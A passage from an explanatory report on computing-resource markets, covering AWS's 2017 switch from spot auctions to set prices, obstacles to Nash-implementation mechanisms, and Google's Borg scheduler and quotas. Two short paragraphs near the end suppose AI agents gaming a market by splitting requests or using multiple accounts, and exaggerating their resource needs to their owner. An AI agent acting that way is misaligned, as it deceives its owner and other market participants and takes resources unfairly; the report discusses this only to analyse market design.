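In November 2017, AWS replaced the auction with prices it sets itself. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) describes this as a simplification, since the old system required customers to understand spot markets and bidding. AWS also promised that prices would change slowly, over days and weeks (Chelupati and Pary, *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*). George and colleagues found that prices for many machine types rose after the switch and kept rising in 2018. They compared prices before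 and after the switch, so other changes in supply or demand may explain part of the increase.

According to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*, Google and Microsoft never auctioned their spare capacity, and Rackspace started its own auction in 2024. An AI agent that rents a spot machine from AWS can decide when and how much to buy, but AWS sets the price, so neither the agent's bidding skill nor the theory of how bidders reach an equilibrium matters.

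### Why these markets do not use Nash implementation

None of the markets described here uses a full Nash-implementation mechanism like those in the earlier sections. Their participants were people, companies or engineering teams, some of which used software to submit bids. It is unclear whether a smaller market has adopted such a mechanism, or whether any pilot in 2025 or 2026 let AI agents trade computing power, energy or bandwidth on their own account.

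One obstacle is the number of messages required. Mirage users rarely revised a bid more than once, while simulated gradient learners in the Kelly mechanism took from 19 to more than 1,800 rounds. At one round an hour, even 19 rounds would take most of a day, and demand could change in the meantime. Software agents could exchange thousands of messages before each allocation, but they would have little reason to be honest in the earlier ones if only the last counted, and they would pay penalties throughout if every message counted.

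Those penalties would be hard to defend to paying customers, because agents can incur them without making a mistake, as D did in the computing pool. PJM instead compensates generators that lose money at its prices.

AI agents would also make it easier to game the market. Mirage's users, who were researchers with other work to do, took four days to find a way around the new rules. A trained agent could test many more strategies in that time, such as splitting its requests or using several accounts.

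### When one owner runs all the agents

Many clusters of AI agents belong to a single company, which can assign resources directly. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google does this in clusters that typically have about 10,000 machines. Users give each job a priority and specify how much processing power, memory and disk space it needs. A central scheduler finds machines that can provide all of these together, and stops lower-priority jobs if necessary. It can therefore handle bundles that no set of separate prices would allocate well.

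Google still uses prices for longer-term decisions. Teams buy quotas that limit how much they can request over several months, and quotas for high-priority jobs cost more. Verma and colleagues report that many teams buy more than they need in case their services grow. Google responds by overselling low-priority quotas, and anyone can submit jobs at the lowest priority, although those jobs may never run. So even a single owner has to deal with teams that have private information and act in their own interest.

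AI agents might also exaggerate their needs, as the teams did, if their owner rewarded each one only for finishing its own tasks. But the owner can change that reward, read the agents' logs and measure how much computing they actually use. The owner can also use prices just to calculate an allocation, by announcing a price, adding up the agents' requests and adjusting the price until the total equals the supply. If the agents report honestly, this needs no payments or penalties.
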